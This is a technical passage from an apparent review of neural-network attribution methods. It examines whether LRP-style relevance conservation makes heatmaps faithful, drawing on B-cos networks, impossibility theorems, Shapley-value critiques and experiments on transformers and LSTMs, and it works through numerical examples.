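A common scale doesn't strictly require conservation either, since dividing any list of non-negative scores by their sum turns them into percentages. According to Achtibat and colleagues, the LRP variant used by Voita and colleagues doesn't conserve relevance when the network multiplies activations. If so, the percentages depend on rescaling the total to 1. Conservation adds a reason to treat the whole as the logit and not just as the sum of whatever scores the method produced. Whether the parts are the right size again depends on the propagation rule.

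### Exact sums as a design principle

Instead of looking for a better rule for existing networks, one can build networks whose exact decomposition is informative. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, replace the weighted sum in each neuron with

‖x‖ · |cos(x, w)|^B · sign(cos(x, w))

where ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector, cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights, and the weight vector w has length 1. For B = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum. For larger B, the neuron responds strongly only if its weights point in nearly the same direction as the input.

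With w = (0.6, 0.8) and B = 2, the input (3, 4) points in the same direction as w, so the neuron outputs the input's full length, 5. The input (5, 0) has the same length, but its cosine with w is 0.6, so the output is 5·0.36 = 1.8, whereas a weighted sum would give 3.

The output also equals a weighted sum whose weights, |cos(x, w)|^(B−1)·w, depend on the input. In a stack of such layers without biases, these weights multiply together into a single set, and each input's contribution is its value times its weight. The contributions add up exactly to the output. *B-cos LM* (2025) converts pre-trained language models and extends this exact sum to a whole network of such bias-free modules, which it calls dynamic linear.

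These maps are informative because of how training shapes the weights. A network of these units can produce a large output only if the weights in each layer align with their inputs, so training to raise the correct class's output pushes the weights toward patterns typical of that class. Exactness alone does not make a map informative. Böhle and colleagues concede that ReLU networks have an exact linear summary of the same kind, which is hard to interpret and typically scores poorly in quantitative tests. *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* (2023), which applies the design to image transformers, likewise notes that an accurate summary need not be interpretable.

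Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, extend the design to networks that process graphs, such as molecules, and distinguish formal exactness from interpretive content in the same way. They tested their maps on data where the correct reasons are known. In one set of molecules, the class depends on which halogen atoms are attached to a ring and where, so the correct explanation is a known group of eight atoms. Their maps matched such groups better than integrated gradients applied to a conventional network, with a small loss in predictive accuracy. Integrated gradients also has a sum rule, so an exact total can't explain the advantage. The comparison is less direct because the networks differed as well as the explanation methods, though the design requires a different network.

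Even here, an input's exact contribution isn't the same as the effect of removing it. For the input (4, 3), the neuron with weights (0.6, 0.8) and B = 2 outputs about 4.61, and each input contributes half, 2.30. Setting the first input to zero lowers the output by 2.69, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 3.17. These drops differ from the contributions because removing an input also changes the input-dependent weights.

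## Theorems on what complete attributions cannot do

Several theorems set general limits on what complete attributions can show. Whether the theorems apply to LRP depends on the propagation rule and on whether the network has biases.

### Completeness without a baseline

Conservation requires LRP's relevance scores to sum to f(x), with no baseline subtracted. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove that this total conflicts with the modest requirement that an input that never affects the output should get zero relevance.

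The proof uses a constant function, f(x) = 5. No input feature affects the output, so every attribution must be zero, and so must their sum. Completeness without a baseline requires the attributions to sum to 5, which is a contradiction. Subtracting the output at a baseline x′ removes the conflict, because the attributions must then sum to f(x) − f(x′) = 5 − 5 = 0.

If a network's weights are all zero and its output neuron has a bias of 5, it always outputs 5. LRP-0 assigns the 5 units to the bias and nothing to the inputs, so it meets the requirement about ignored inputs but isn't complete. Splitting the bias's share equally among the inputs makes the attribution complete but gives relevance to inputs the network ignores. The theorem shows that no treatment of biases can meet both requirements. It doesn't apply to ReLU networks without biases, because zero is the only constant they can compute.

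With a baseline, the two requirements are compatible but leave little freedom. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that if f depends on only one input, that input must receive exactly f(x) − f(x′). For the saturating function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) with a baseline of 0 and x = 2, that amount is 1, but LRP-0 gives 0.

A further condition is linearity, which means the attribution for a sum of functions is the sum of their attributions. If small changes to the function change the attribution only slightly, any method with all these properties equals gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder limited by the function's maximum curvature. A linear model has no curvature, so the match is exact. The positive-only rule gives 5 and 0 for 7·x1 − x2 at (1, 2), instead of 7 and −2, so it can't be linear.

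This result is less informative for ReLU networks than Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest, because these networks have sharp bends where curvature isn't defined. Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose smoothing the bends, but curvature rises as the smoothing is reduced, so the upper bound on the remainder grows without limit. The saturating function shows that the gap can be real.

### One number per input

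One might also want an attribution to reflect how the function behaves near x. Taimeskhanov and Garreau tried requiring zero attribution for any input that has no effect near x, and found that this contradicts completeness even with a baseline. The saturating function is flat around x = 2, so the attribution there would have to be 0 under the local requirement but 1 under completeness.

Srinivas and Fleuret prove a related conflict between completeness and weak dependence on the input for the class of piecewise-linear functions, which includes ReLU networks. On each piece, such a function has the form w·x + b. A map is weakly dependent on the input if it depends only on the piece's w and b, and so stays the same throughout the piece. Their version of completeness is looser than a sum rule and requires only that some fixed formula recover f(x) from the map and x together. In a network without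 biases, the gradient meets both conditions, because its dot product with x equals the output.

When the function has a bias, the attribution and the input are no longer enough to recover the output. For example, max(0, 2·x − 1) equals 2·x − 1 above x = 0.5, and weak dependence allows only one number for that whole piece. If the number is the slope, 2, then max(0, 2·x − 0.5) gets the same number. At x = 1 the two functions output 1 and 1.5, so no formula can recover both outputs from the same 2 and the same x. Reporting the bias instead would lose the slope. In general, a piece with D inputs has D weights and a bias, and D attributions can't represent all D + 1 of those numbers.

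This counting argument works only if the map changes continuously with the weights. Otherwise, a single number could encode both slope and bias by interleaving their digits. This gap in the proof hardly matters, because such an encoding would not normally count as an attribution.

LRP-0 is weakly dependent, since dividing each relevance by its input gives the gradient, but it is not complete when a network has biases. Adding hidden biases to the two-input network raised its output at (1, 2) from 5 to 6 without changing the relevances. The positive-only rule is complete but not weakly dependent, even without biases. Its relevance per unit of x1 is 3 at (1, 2) and 5 at (1, 1), although both points lie on the same linear piece.

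Srinivas and Fleuret avoid the conflict by reporting the biases' shares alongside the gradient. For the function above, the pair (2, −1) is constant on the piece and recovers the output as 2·x − 1. They concede that combining the two into a single heatmap, as FullGrad does, brings the conflict back.

They illustrate the cost of completeness with a function that equals x1 + 3·x2 when both inputs are at most 1, and 3·x1 + x2 when both are above 1. A ReLU network with the same two pieces is x1 + 3·x2 + 2·max(0, x1 − 1) − 2·max(0, x2 − 1), for positive inputs. With a baseline of zero:

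| Input | Output | Integrated gradients | LRP-0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | 2.5 and 3.5 | 4.5 and 1.5 |
| (2, 2) | 8 | 4 and 4 | 6 and 2 |
| (4, 4) | 16 | 10 and 6 | 12 and 4 |

Srinivas and Fleuret find the first two rows of integrated gradients counter-intuitive, because the output is three times as sensitive to x1 as to x2 at all these points. But in the ReLU network, setting x1 to zero at (1.5, 1.5) lowers the output by 2.5, and setting x2 to zero lowers it by 3.5. Integrated gradients correctly reflects these effects of removal, while LRP-0 correctly reflects the slope. Both maps sum to the output here, though LRP-0's does so only because the two biases absorb −2 and 2 units, which cancel. A reader therefore can't tell from the total whether a map reflects the effect of removal or the slope.

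### No better than guessing

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked what an attribution lets a user infer about how the model responds when one input changes. A loan applicant may want to know whether raising or lowering some quantity would help, a question known as recourse. A doctor may want to know whether a model reacts at all to a watermark on an X-ray. The paper cites a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

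The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. Linearity here means only that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

Three functions of a single input are enough to show the problem at x = 2, with a baseline of 0:

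| Function | Value at 0 | Value at 2 | Slope at 2 | Complete attribution | LRP-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2·x − 3·max(0, x − 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 − max(0, 1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every complete method gives x an attribution of 1 in all three cases. Someone who sees only this attribution can't tell whether raising x would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. Linearity extends the example to models with more inputs, because adding functions of the other inputs doesn't change x's attribution.

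The general proof works the same way. It starts with any two behaviours near x, such as rising and falling, and bends each function outside that neighbourhood so that f(x) − f(x′), the difference from the baseline value, equals the same chosen number. Both functions then get the same attribution. This requires a baseline that lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood and a class of models rich enough to contain the bent functions. Large enough ReLU networks qualify because they can compute any continuous piecewise-linear function. Linear models don't, because their slope near x also fixes their value at the baseline.

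Under the theorem, a user's worst-case chance of recognizing a rising function and worst-case chance of recognizing a falling one add up to at most 1. This is "no better than guessing" because a coin toss also achieves a sum of 1.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proposes attributions for groups of features, presents its own impossibility result as more surprising than the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, because its result needs only one group of correlated features, while it associates their theorem with complex, highly nonlinear functions. Their theorem does require a rich class of models, but the functions that cause the problem can be as simple as those in the table, which each have a single bend.

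A better objection is that worst cases may be rare. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider averages. One of their examples is f(x) = a·x² − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline values have a mean of 0 and a mean square between 0.5 and 1, the attribution has the wrong sign for the slope in about 29% to 31% of these models. (Their statement of the result omits the condition on the mean, but their proof uses it.)

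They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment, both on recourse and on whether an input mattered. The gradient and two other local methods did much better on some tabular datasets. On images, every method performed about as well as guessing, but the test used single pixels, so it is weak evidence about whether a heatmap highlights the right region.

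#### Whether the theorem covers LRP

Bilodeau and colleagues define an attribution method as a rule applied to a function, a baseline and an input. LRP takes a network instead of a function, and most of its rules can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function, so they don't fit the definition. LRP-0 does fit it on ReLU networks, because there it equals gradient times input. It is also linear in their sense, since in an additive model the derivative with respect to an input depends only on that input's term.

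But LRP-0 isn't complete when the network has biases, so the theorem doesn't cover it. In the table, its relevances of 2, −2 and 0 correctly show whether each function rises, falls or stays flat. It can distinguish them because the biases absorb −1, 3 and 1 units of relevance.

A rule that sends the whole score to the inputs loses this ability, because with only one input it has to give x a relevance of 1 in all three networks. Splitting the bias shares among the inputs therefore removes information about the slope. The theorem doesn't apply to the positive-only rule, which isn't linear, but that rule also gives 1 for the first two functions, so it doesn't distinguish a rising function from a falling one either.

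LRP-0 is complete relative to zero when the network has no biases, but that class of models is too restricted for the theorem to apply, because a ReLU network without biases is linear on the straight line between zero and x.

### Shapley values and logical irrelevance

Shapley values are complete by construction, but Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that these values can still mislead. They compare Shapley values with logic-based explanations. A set of inputs guarantees a prediction if the classifier returns that prediction whenever those inputs keep their values, whatever the other inputs are. An input is irrelevant if no minimal guaranteeing set contains it.

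One of their examples has three binary inputs. The classifier outputs x2 when x1 = 1, and x3 when x1 = 0. At (1, 0, 1) it outputs 0. Fixing x1 and x2 guarantees this, and no other minimal set does, so x3 is irrelevant. To calculate Shapley values, they average the output over all possible values of the inputs not yet known:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a minimal guaranteeing set | Yes | Yes | No | |
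| Shapley value | −0.25 | −0.375 | 0.125 | −0.5 |

The attributions correctly sum to −0.5, which is the output of 0 minus the average output of 0.5 over all inputs. But the irrelevant input, x3, gets 0.125. Before x1 is known, learning that x3 = 1 raises the average output from 0.5 to 0.75. The Shapley value is an average over orders of revealing the inputs, and some of those orders include this increase.

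Other functions give worse results, such as a Shapley value of zero for an input in a guaranteeing set, or a higher rank for an irrelevant input than for a relevant one. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva prove that functions with such problems exist for any number of inputs above two or three. Small examples extend easily to more inputs because adding inputs that a function ignores changes neither the Shapley values of the others nor the minimal guaranteeing sets. The theorem doesn't establish how often trained models have these problems.

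A defender of Shapley values can reply that the two methods answer different questions. The input x3 does affect this classifier, because it decides the output whenever x1 = 0. Shapley values are guaranteed to be zero only for inputs that never affect the output, and 0.125 correctly measures how much x3 shifts the expected output on average. On this view, the mistake is to treat that number as a sign that x3 helps guarantee the prediction.

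The defender can also argue that the result depends on the choice of average. With a fixed baseline of (1, 1, 1), the Shapley values are 0, −1 and 0, so x3 gets zero. But x1 also gets zero, although it belongs to the only minimal guaranteeing set. Huang and Marques-Silva propose an alternative score that always separates relevant inputs from irrelevant ones. It requires listing all the minimal sets, which they acknowledge is difficult for complex models.

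Their theorem is about Shapley values and doesn't apply to LRP, but some LRP rules fail more plainly. The network max(0, x1 + x2) − max(0, x2) equals x1 whenever both inputs are zero or positive, so x2 has no effect there. At (1, 1), the hidden neurons contribute 2 and −1 to the score of 1. The positive-only rule assigns all the relevance to the first neuron and then divides it equally between the inputs, so x2 gets 0.5 even though relevance is conserved at every neuron. The Shapley value and LRP-0 relevance of x2 are both zero.

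### Another meaning of "complete"

Some papers from 2026 use "complete" for an unrelated property. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, call a ranking complete if it places one feature above the other in every pair. The flat map (2.5, 2.5) for the two-input network is complete in the usual sense but not in theirs, because the two inputs tie. Their theorem, which has no bearing on conservation, is that no ranking can be faithful, stable under retraining and complete in this sense when features are strongly correlated, because equally good models can rank those features in opposite orders.

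Recent papers also misreport the earlier theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that SHAP is both complete and linear, and that integrated gradients is too under mild conditions. Their theorem rules out certain inferences from the resulting numbers. But Caraker and colleagues write that Bilodeau and colleagues proved completeness and linearity incompatible, and Sarpong and Commey describe the result as ruling out any method that satisfies a small set of reasonable requirements.

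### What the theorems leave standing

A complete attribution map of a particular model can still be correct and useful. The theorems rule out only conclusions drawn from completeness alone, such as the conclusion that raising an input with a positive attribution would raise the output. Knowing more about the model can justify that conclusion. For example, if the model is linear, methods that are complete and linear describe it exactly.

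Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably shows whether the output responds to very small changes in an input. For larger changes, they recommend running the model on altered inputs. In their example, a user wants to know whether changing ten watermark pixels by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs detect over 90% of such effects without false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so a heatmap could help narrow down which pixels to test.

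## What experiments show about conservation and faithfulness

The theorems don't establish how often a map with the right total misleads people about a trained network. Most experiments on this question use removal tests, which delete inputs in order of relevance and record how the network's score changes. If a map is faithful, the score should fall quickly when the most relevant inputs are deleted first and slowly when the least relevant are deleted first.

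These tests use only the ranking of the inputs, so they can't detect a wrong total. They can only show whether changes meant to restore conservation also improve the ranking.

### Two ways to treat attention

In 2022, Ali and colleagues tested conservation in several transformers by comparing total relevance with the model's output, and tested faithfulness by running removal tests on the same models. Gradient times input didn't conserve the output, and they traced the failure to attention and layer normalization. Holding the attention weights and the normalization divisor constant brought total relevance closer to the output and improved the removal test results.

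That result favours conservation, but the same change also alters which inputs receive relevance. In the earlier RMSNorm example, holding the divisor constant restored the total but removed the second input's share. The ranking could have improved because relevance was distributed differently among the inputs, not because the total was conserved.

AttnLRP conserves less relevance than the method of Ali and colleagues because it lets the softmax absorb relevance. But in 2024, Achtibat and colleagues reported that AttnLRP did better on removal tests.

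You et al. compared the two methods on a different measure. They call the variant with constant attention weights CP-LRP. They used versions of BERT, a 12-layer language model, that classify film reviews as positive or negative. The SST dataset consists of single sentences, and IMDB of whole reviews. They masked each token in turn, recorded how far the logit fell, and correlated these drops with the tokens' relevance.

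They also ran removal tests. The "gap" in the table is the average result when the least relevant tokens are removed first minus the average when the most relevant are removed first, so a larger gap is better. Attention rollout, one of the comparison methods, multiplies attention weights across layers and has no rule that its scores must sum to the logit.

| Method | SST: correlation | SST: gap | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: gap |
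|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Removal effects | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On SST, CP-LRP matches the removal effects much better than AttnLRP does, but its gap is slightly smaller. On IMDB, the correlations are almost the same and CP-LRP has the larger gap. CP-LRP conserves more relevance, so its correlation on SST fits the view that conservation helps. Integrated gradients doesn't fit that view, because it is complete and yet its correlation is about zero on both datasets. (It measures each token against a baseline and doesn't mask it, so part of the disagreement may come from a different idea of what it means for a token to be absent.)

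The last row is a reason for caution about the removal tests. Ranking tokens by their true removal effects gives a smaller gap than either LRP variant, and on IMDB the gap is less than half as large. A long review may express the same opinion several times, so deleting any one phrase changes little, but deleting all of them changes the prediction. Measuring effects one token at a time misses this. The IMDB tests also deleted blocks of 16 tokens, whereas the correlations used single tokens.

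The totals had almost no influence on these numbers, because You and colleagues scaled every map to sum to one, and a correlation doesn't depend on scale anyway. Scaling matters only if a map's total is negative, because dividing by it then reverses every sign in the map. AttnLRP's softmax rule can produce negative totals, but You and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

You et al. also switched from AttnLRP to CP-LRP in only some layers. Each switch removes one softmax that absorbs relevance, so every switch should help if conservation is what matters. On SST, switching only the upper six layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly more than switching all twelve did. Switching only the lower six raised it to 0.29. You et al. conclude that the gains are concentrated in the middle and later layers, but on IMDB, switching only the top two layers lowered the correlation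 from 0.25 to 0.20.

In another experiment, they trained a small attention network without a softmax to read handwritten digits, shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, and it reached 85% accuracy. As with the three-factor product, AttnLRP's maps depended on the order of multiplication. The maps for the two versions of the network had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and of 0.07 and −0.07 with the removal effects. Without a softmax, AttnLRP's rule for products passes on all the relevance except what the stabilizer absorbs, so lost relevance can't explain the poor match with the removal effects.

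Integrated gradients gave identical maps for the two versions, but the correlation between those maps and the removal effects was −0.37. This network is small and far from state of the art, and blacking out one of 196 pixels may often have a tiny effect.

### Maps that sum to zero

*HiLRP* tests LRP on image transformers that progressively merge neighbouring patches, such as Swin and PVT. Some operations in these networks had no published rules, so the study applied AttnLRP where it could and used plain gradients elsewhere. It compared this makeshift extension with a new method, HiLRP, which has a rule for each type of operation. For both methods, it reports the sum of the pixel relevances as a fraction of the logit, and the Pointing Game score, which is the share of 100 images in which the most relevant pixel lay on the object.

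| Network | Extended AttnLRP: total | Hits | HiLRP: total | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 98% | 0.77 | 96% |
| PVT-v2 | 0.00 | 80% | 0.38 | 98% |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 84% | 0.13 | 96% |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 93% | 0.35 | 97% |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 89% | 0.16 | 96% |

The zero totals come from normalization layers, which pass on no relevance when software differentiates the divisor. The problem isn't visible in the maps. A map that sums to zero still has a highest value, and on EfficientViT-B2 that value fell on the object 93% of the time. The highest value fell on the object even more often in the map with more than three times the correct total.

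HiLRP scored higher than the extension on the four networks where the extension's relevance summed to zero. But HiLRP also handles attention differently and gives positive weights extra influence, so better conservation may not explain the higher scores. HiLRP's total relevance ranges from 13% to 77% of the logit, while its hit rate stays between 96% and 98%.

*HiLRP* describes its method as conservation-valid, but its proof covers only the tokens inside the network. The paper acknowledges that the rules for the first layers change the total relevance before it reaches the pixels. It reports pixel totals between one sixth and four fifths of the logit, although its lowest figure, 0.13, is closer to one eighth. The pixel relevances in these heatmaps therefore do not add up to the logit for any network in the table.

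The Pointing Game also tests plausibility more than faithfulness. The objects in these photographs are mostly large and central, and *HiLRP* found that a fixed bright spot in the middle of the frame scores extremely well, even though it depends on neither the image nor the network.

One study tested HiLRP with both treatments of attention. Holding the attention weights constant preserved 82% of the relevance, compared with 29% under AttnLRP's softmax rule. But on ViT-B, a standard image transformer, the softmax rule located objects better, even though its conservation error was more than twice as large. The study still chose the more conserving rule because it treats a true division of the logit as a goal in itself.

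A better test of faithfulness in the same study compares maps with estimated Shapley values for image segments. The numbers below are rank correlations over 50 images, with a margin of error of about 0.06.

| Method | Swin-T | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiLRP | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

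Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of a late layer by their gradients, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Neither has a sum rule. Integrated gradients came well behind Grad-CAM on two of the three networks. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are both complete, so integrated gradients should have had an advantage if completeness made maps similar. The comparison leaves out the extended AttnLRP, so it can't show whether the LRP maps that summed to zero were less faithful than those of HiLRP.

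*HiLRP* abandons Faithfulness Correlation, a common measure of faithfulness that compares attributions with how much masking parts of the image changes the output. Over 118 combinations of network and method, the average score ranged only from −0.072 to 0.085, while scores for individual images typically varied by 0.23. *HiLRP* concludes that the measure can't separate good methods from bad ones because the networks are robust, so masking a region barely changes their output.

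This conclusion may be slightly too strong, because the spread for single images overstates the uncertainty of an average. If each average covers the benchmark's 100 images, its standard error is about 0.023, so the largest differences may be real. But correlations this close to zero are of little practical use and shouldn't be used to claim that a conserving method is more faithful.

### A language model with most of the logit missing

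*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reports both relevance totals and causal tests for language models. Its method, LTP, starts from the direction in the model's final layer that raises the logit of the chosen word and carries it backward through the network. Where several paths lead through a component, LTP gives them fixed weights that sum to one. LTP uses AttnLRP's softmax rule, so it doesn't conserve the logit.

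On 200 factual prompts, the deviation from conservation was 0.73 for LTP, 1.01 for gradient times input and 6.59 for the gradient alone. The paper interprets this as a sign that LTP's total relevance stays much closer to the logit than the totals of the other two methods. If the deviation is the gap between the total and the logit as a fraction of the logit, LTP's total is still missing about three quarters of the logit. The total for gradient times input would be close to zero, which the normalization before the output layer should cause.

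Jantsch and colleagues also write that the softmax consumes a small proportion of the relevance, about 2.3% per layer. Their main test model, Llama 3.1 8B, has 32 layers, so losing 2.3% of the logit at each layer adds up to about 74%. The two figures therefore agree if they come from that model, and the loss is small only within a single layer.

LTP nevertheless did well on removal tests. One test replaced the embeddings of the highest-ranked tokens with zeros, and another did the same to all the other tokens. The score is the average probability of the correct word in the second test minus the average in the first.

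| Method | Factual prompts | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Average attention weight | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |

Integrated gradients is complete, but LTP and the average attention weight both scored higher on all three tasks. LTP loses most of the logit, and the average attention weight isn't a share of the logit. So among these methods, having the right total doesn't predict a good ranking. The comparison doesn't include CP-LRP or AttnLRP, so it leaves open whether a version of LTP that conserved more would have done better or worse.

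Jantsch and colleagues also compared LTP with activation patching, which overwrites one component's activation during a forward pass and measures how the output changes. The model had to complete sentences by naming the person who receives something. Across all 1,024 attention heads, LTP's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the measured effects, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. For heads with a clear effect, LTP's scores always had the correct sign. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, because about 900 of them have almost no effect and their order is mostly noise.

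These are direct measurements of the network's behaviour, and a method that misses most of the logit still agreed well with them. This is strong evidence that conservation isn't necessary for finding the components that matter. But the sizes can be wrong even when the ranks and signs agree, and anyone who needs each head's share of the logit would still need a correct total.

Removal scores for components call for more caution. When Jantsch and colleagues switched a model's components back on in the order LTP ranked them, the probability of the correct word rose above 140% of its normal value, then fell as the components that lower it returned. A ranking therefore scores higher on this test if it puts those opposing components last. A faithful explanation would include them, because they help determine the full model's output.

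One of their checks comes close to holding conservation fixed. They varied the weights of the different paths, for example between the part of a gated neuron that carries content and the gate that scales it. For a single neuron, each path carries the same total, so changing the balance doesn't change how much relevance the neuron passes down. The best balance depended on the task. Ranking input tokens worked best with 50% to 70% of the weight on the content paths. Ranking components worked best with about 20%, and results declined sharply above that. Part of this variation may come from the softmax, which absorbs more relevance when more goes to the queries and keys.

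### Tasks with known answers

Even after a removal test, researchers can disagree about which relevance map is correct. They have tried to avoid this by choosing tasks for which they know each input's contribution in advance.

Arras and colleagues trained small LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers hidden in a sequence. An LSTM reads a sequence step by step and multiplies signals by gates that control how much of each signal passes through. LRP must divide the relevance of each product between the gate and the signal. The researchers compared rules that give all of it to the signal, split it equally, or split it according to the values of the two factors. All of these rules conserve relevance at the product, but on subtraction, only the rule that gives everything to the signal reliably recovered the two numbers' contributions.

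Every rule in this experiment assigns the same total relevance but divides it differently, and the result depends on the division. The experiment also shows that a conserving method can succeed. The rule that worked treats the gates as constants, just as CP-LRP treats attention weights, which is sensible if the gates only let the right numbers through. In a task where how the gates select numbers was the main thing to explain, the same rule would assign them no relevance.

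Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods Using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of LSTMs by hand so that how they worked was known. The networks solved simple tasks about strings of symbols perfectly. None of the five attribution methods tested, including LRP, produced the maps expected from how the networks worked.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* uses the problem of forecasting the Lorenz-63 system, whose equations are known. The system is a simplified, chaotic model of convection with three variables. A network with three hidden layers learned to predict the system's state a short time ahead with almost perfect accuracy. The study then calculated reference explanations from the equations, without using the network.

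The study uses three reference explanations because it found no single true one. The first is the derivative of the true system, which copies the formula of the gradient method. The second multiplies that derivative by the current state, as gradient times input does, and the third averages it along a path from a baseline, as integrated gradients does. When the study compared all the maps at 500 points, each reference correlated most with the methods that share its formula. LRP fell in the same group as gradient times input, and correlations between that group and the gradient group were close to zero.

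Within the LRP group, replacing the epsilon rule with the positive-only rule in only the layer before the output lowered the correlation with gradient times input from 0.95 to 0.68, or to 0.50 if one ignores signs. The study points out that counting only positive contributions can distort forecasts that depend on a balance between opposing forces.

Reference explanations based on the true system's equations can't settle whether LRP is faithful. The reference for LRP uses the formula for gradient times input, so a rule that reproduces that formula has a built-in advantage. The references also describe the true system rather than the network. If LRP disagrees with them, the network may have learned something other than the equations, and LRP's explanation may correctly reflect that. In the study, explanations could depart furthest from the physics where the network's forecasts were best.

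*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* has a similar design with 128 simulated genes. The researchers specified which genes regulate which others, generated millions of artificial cells, and trained a neural network to predict the effect of perturbing one gene. They then used LRP to trace the prediction for each gene back to the perturbed gene's level in an unperturbed cell, and compared the results with the regulatory links they had specified. As a control, they scored the same maps against 999 random gene networks in which every gene kept its number of connections.

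The LRP maps identified direct regulations better than chance (p = 0.001), but only modestly. They didn't recover whether one gene raises or lowers another, or the total effect including indirect regulation. Relevance assigned to the perturbation signal did about as well as the network's predictions. When the true regulations were only partly known, none of the maps beat the random networks.

The network may be the source of the mismatch here too. It predicted the main directions of change correctly, but across all genes its errors were larger than those of a simple average (0.855 against 0.606). A faithful map of a network that learned the regulations imperfectly should differ from the true regulations.

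The study's most useful measure was the share of absolute relevance that went to the perturbation signal, calculated for each perturbation. This share had a rank correlation of 0.90 with prediction quality, and 0.67 after the researchers accounted for simple properties of the output. The measure doesn't depend on conservation, which requires only the signed relevances to sum to the output.

### Manipulated heatmaps

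Someone can also alter a heatmap on purpose. In *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely visible changes to images that left the network's output almost the same but turned the heatmap into one of their choosing. This worked on LRP as well as on gradient-based methods.

The two-input network can show how this is possible. Raising x2 from 2.99 to 3.01 switches h1 off, but the score is the same at both points:

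| Input | Score | LRP-0 | Positive-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2.99) | 4.01 | 7 and −2.99 | 1.02 and 2.99 |
| (1, 3.01) | 4.01 | 1 and 3.01 | 1 and 3.01 |

Under LRP-0, x2's relevance goes from negative to more than half of the total, yet both maps sum to 4.01. An attacker who keeps the logit fixed also keeps the conserved total fixed, so comparing the two can't reveal the manipulation. The positive-only rule conserves relevance just as well, but its map barely responds to this particular change, so how easily a map changes depends on the rule and not on the map's total.

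Dombrowski and colleagues blame the curvature of the function the network computes, and a ReLU's sharp bend is an extreme case. They propose replacing each ReLU with a smooth curve when computing the explanation. This makes the map more stable, but the map then explains a slightly different function from the one the network in use computes. Their later paper, *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), adds defences that penalize large weights or curvature during training.

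The stabilizer also smooths this jump, but relevance is no longer conserved. With ε = 1 at the hidden neurons, the two maps become (0.86, 2.33) and (0.80, 2.41), and each sums to about 3.2 instead of 4.01.

Researchers can also test whether an explanation stays stable under harmless changes to the image. *HiLRP* shifted photographs by whole windows of the Swin network, which changed the network's internal activations only a little. HiLRP's maps before and after the shift had a rank correlation of about 0.90, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for gradient maps. But HiLRP also reduces noise by favouring positive weights, so this comparison can't show that conservation made the maps stable.

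### Changing conservation alone

None of the transformer experiments changes how much relevance a method conserves without also changing how it divides relevance. CP-LRP conserves more than AttnLRP but assigns no relevance to the queries and keys. HiLRP differs from the extended AttnLRP in several rules, and LTP is compared with methods built on other principles. The arithmetic tasks vary the division while holding conservation fixed, so they cannot show whether conservation itself affects faithfulness.

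The epsilon rule would allow a cleaner experiment. Raising ε changes both the total relevance and how it is distributed across the map, and rescaling each map to the correct total would separate the two effects.

The two-input network at (1, 2) can serve as a first test. The table gives the infidelity of each map with and without rescaling to the score of 5. Infidelity is the average squared error when the map is used to predict the effect of removing x1, x2 or both.

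| ε at the hidden neurons | Relevances | Total | Infidelity | Infidelity after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 and −2 | 5 | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| 1 | 3.75 and −0.5 | 3.25 | 1.96 | 3.06 |
| 3 | 2 and 0 | 2 | 4.67 | 2.67 |
| 9 | 0.85 and 0.1 | 0.95 | 8.48 | 2.85 |

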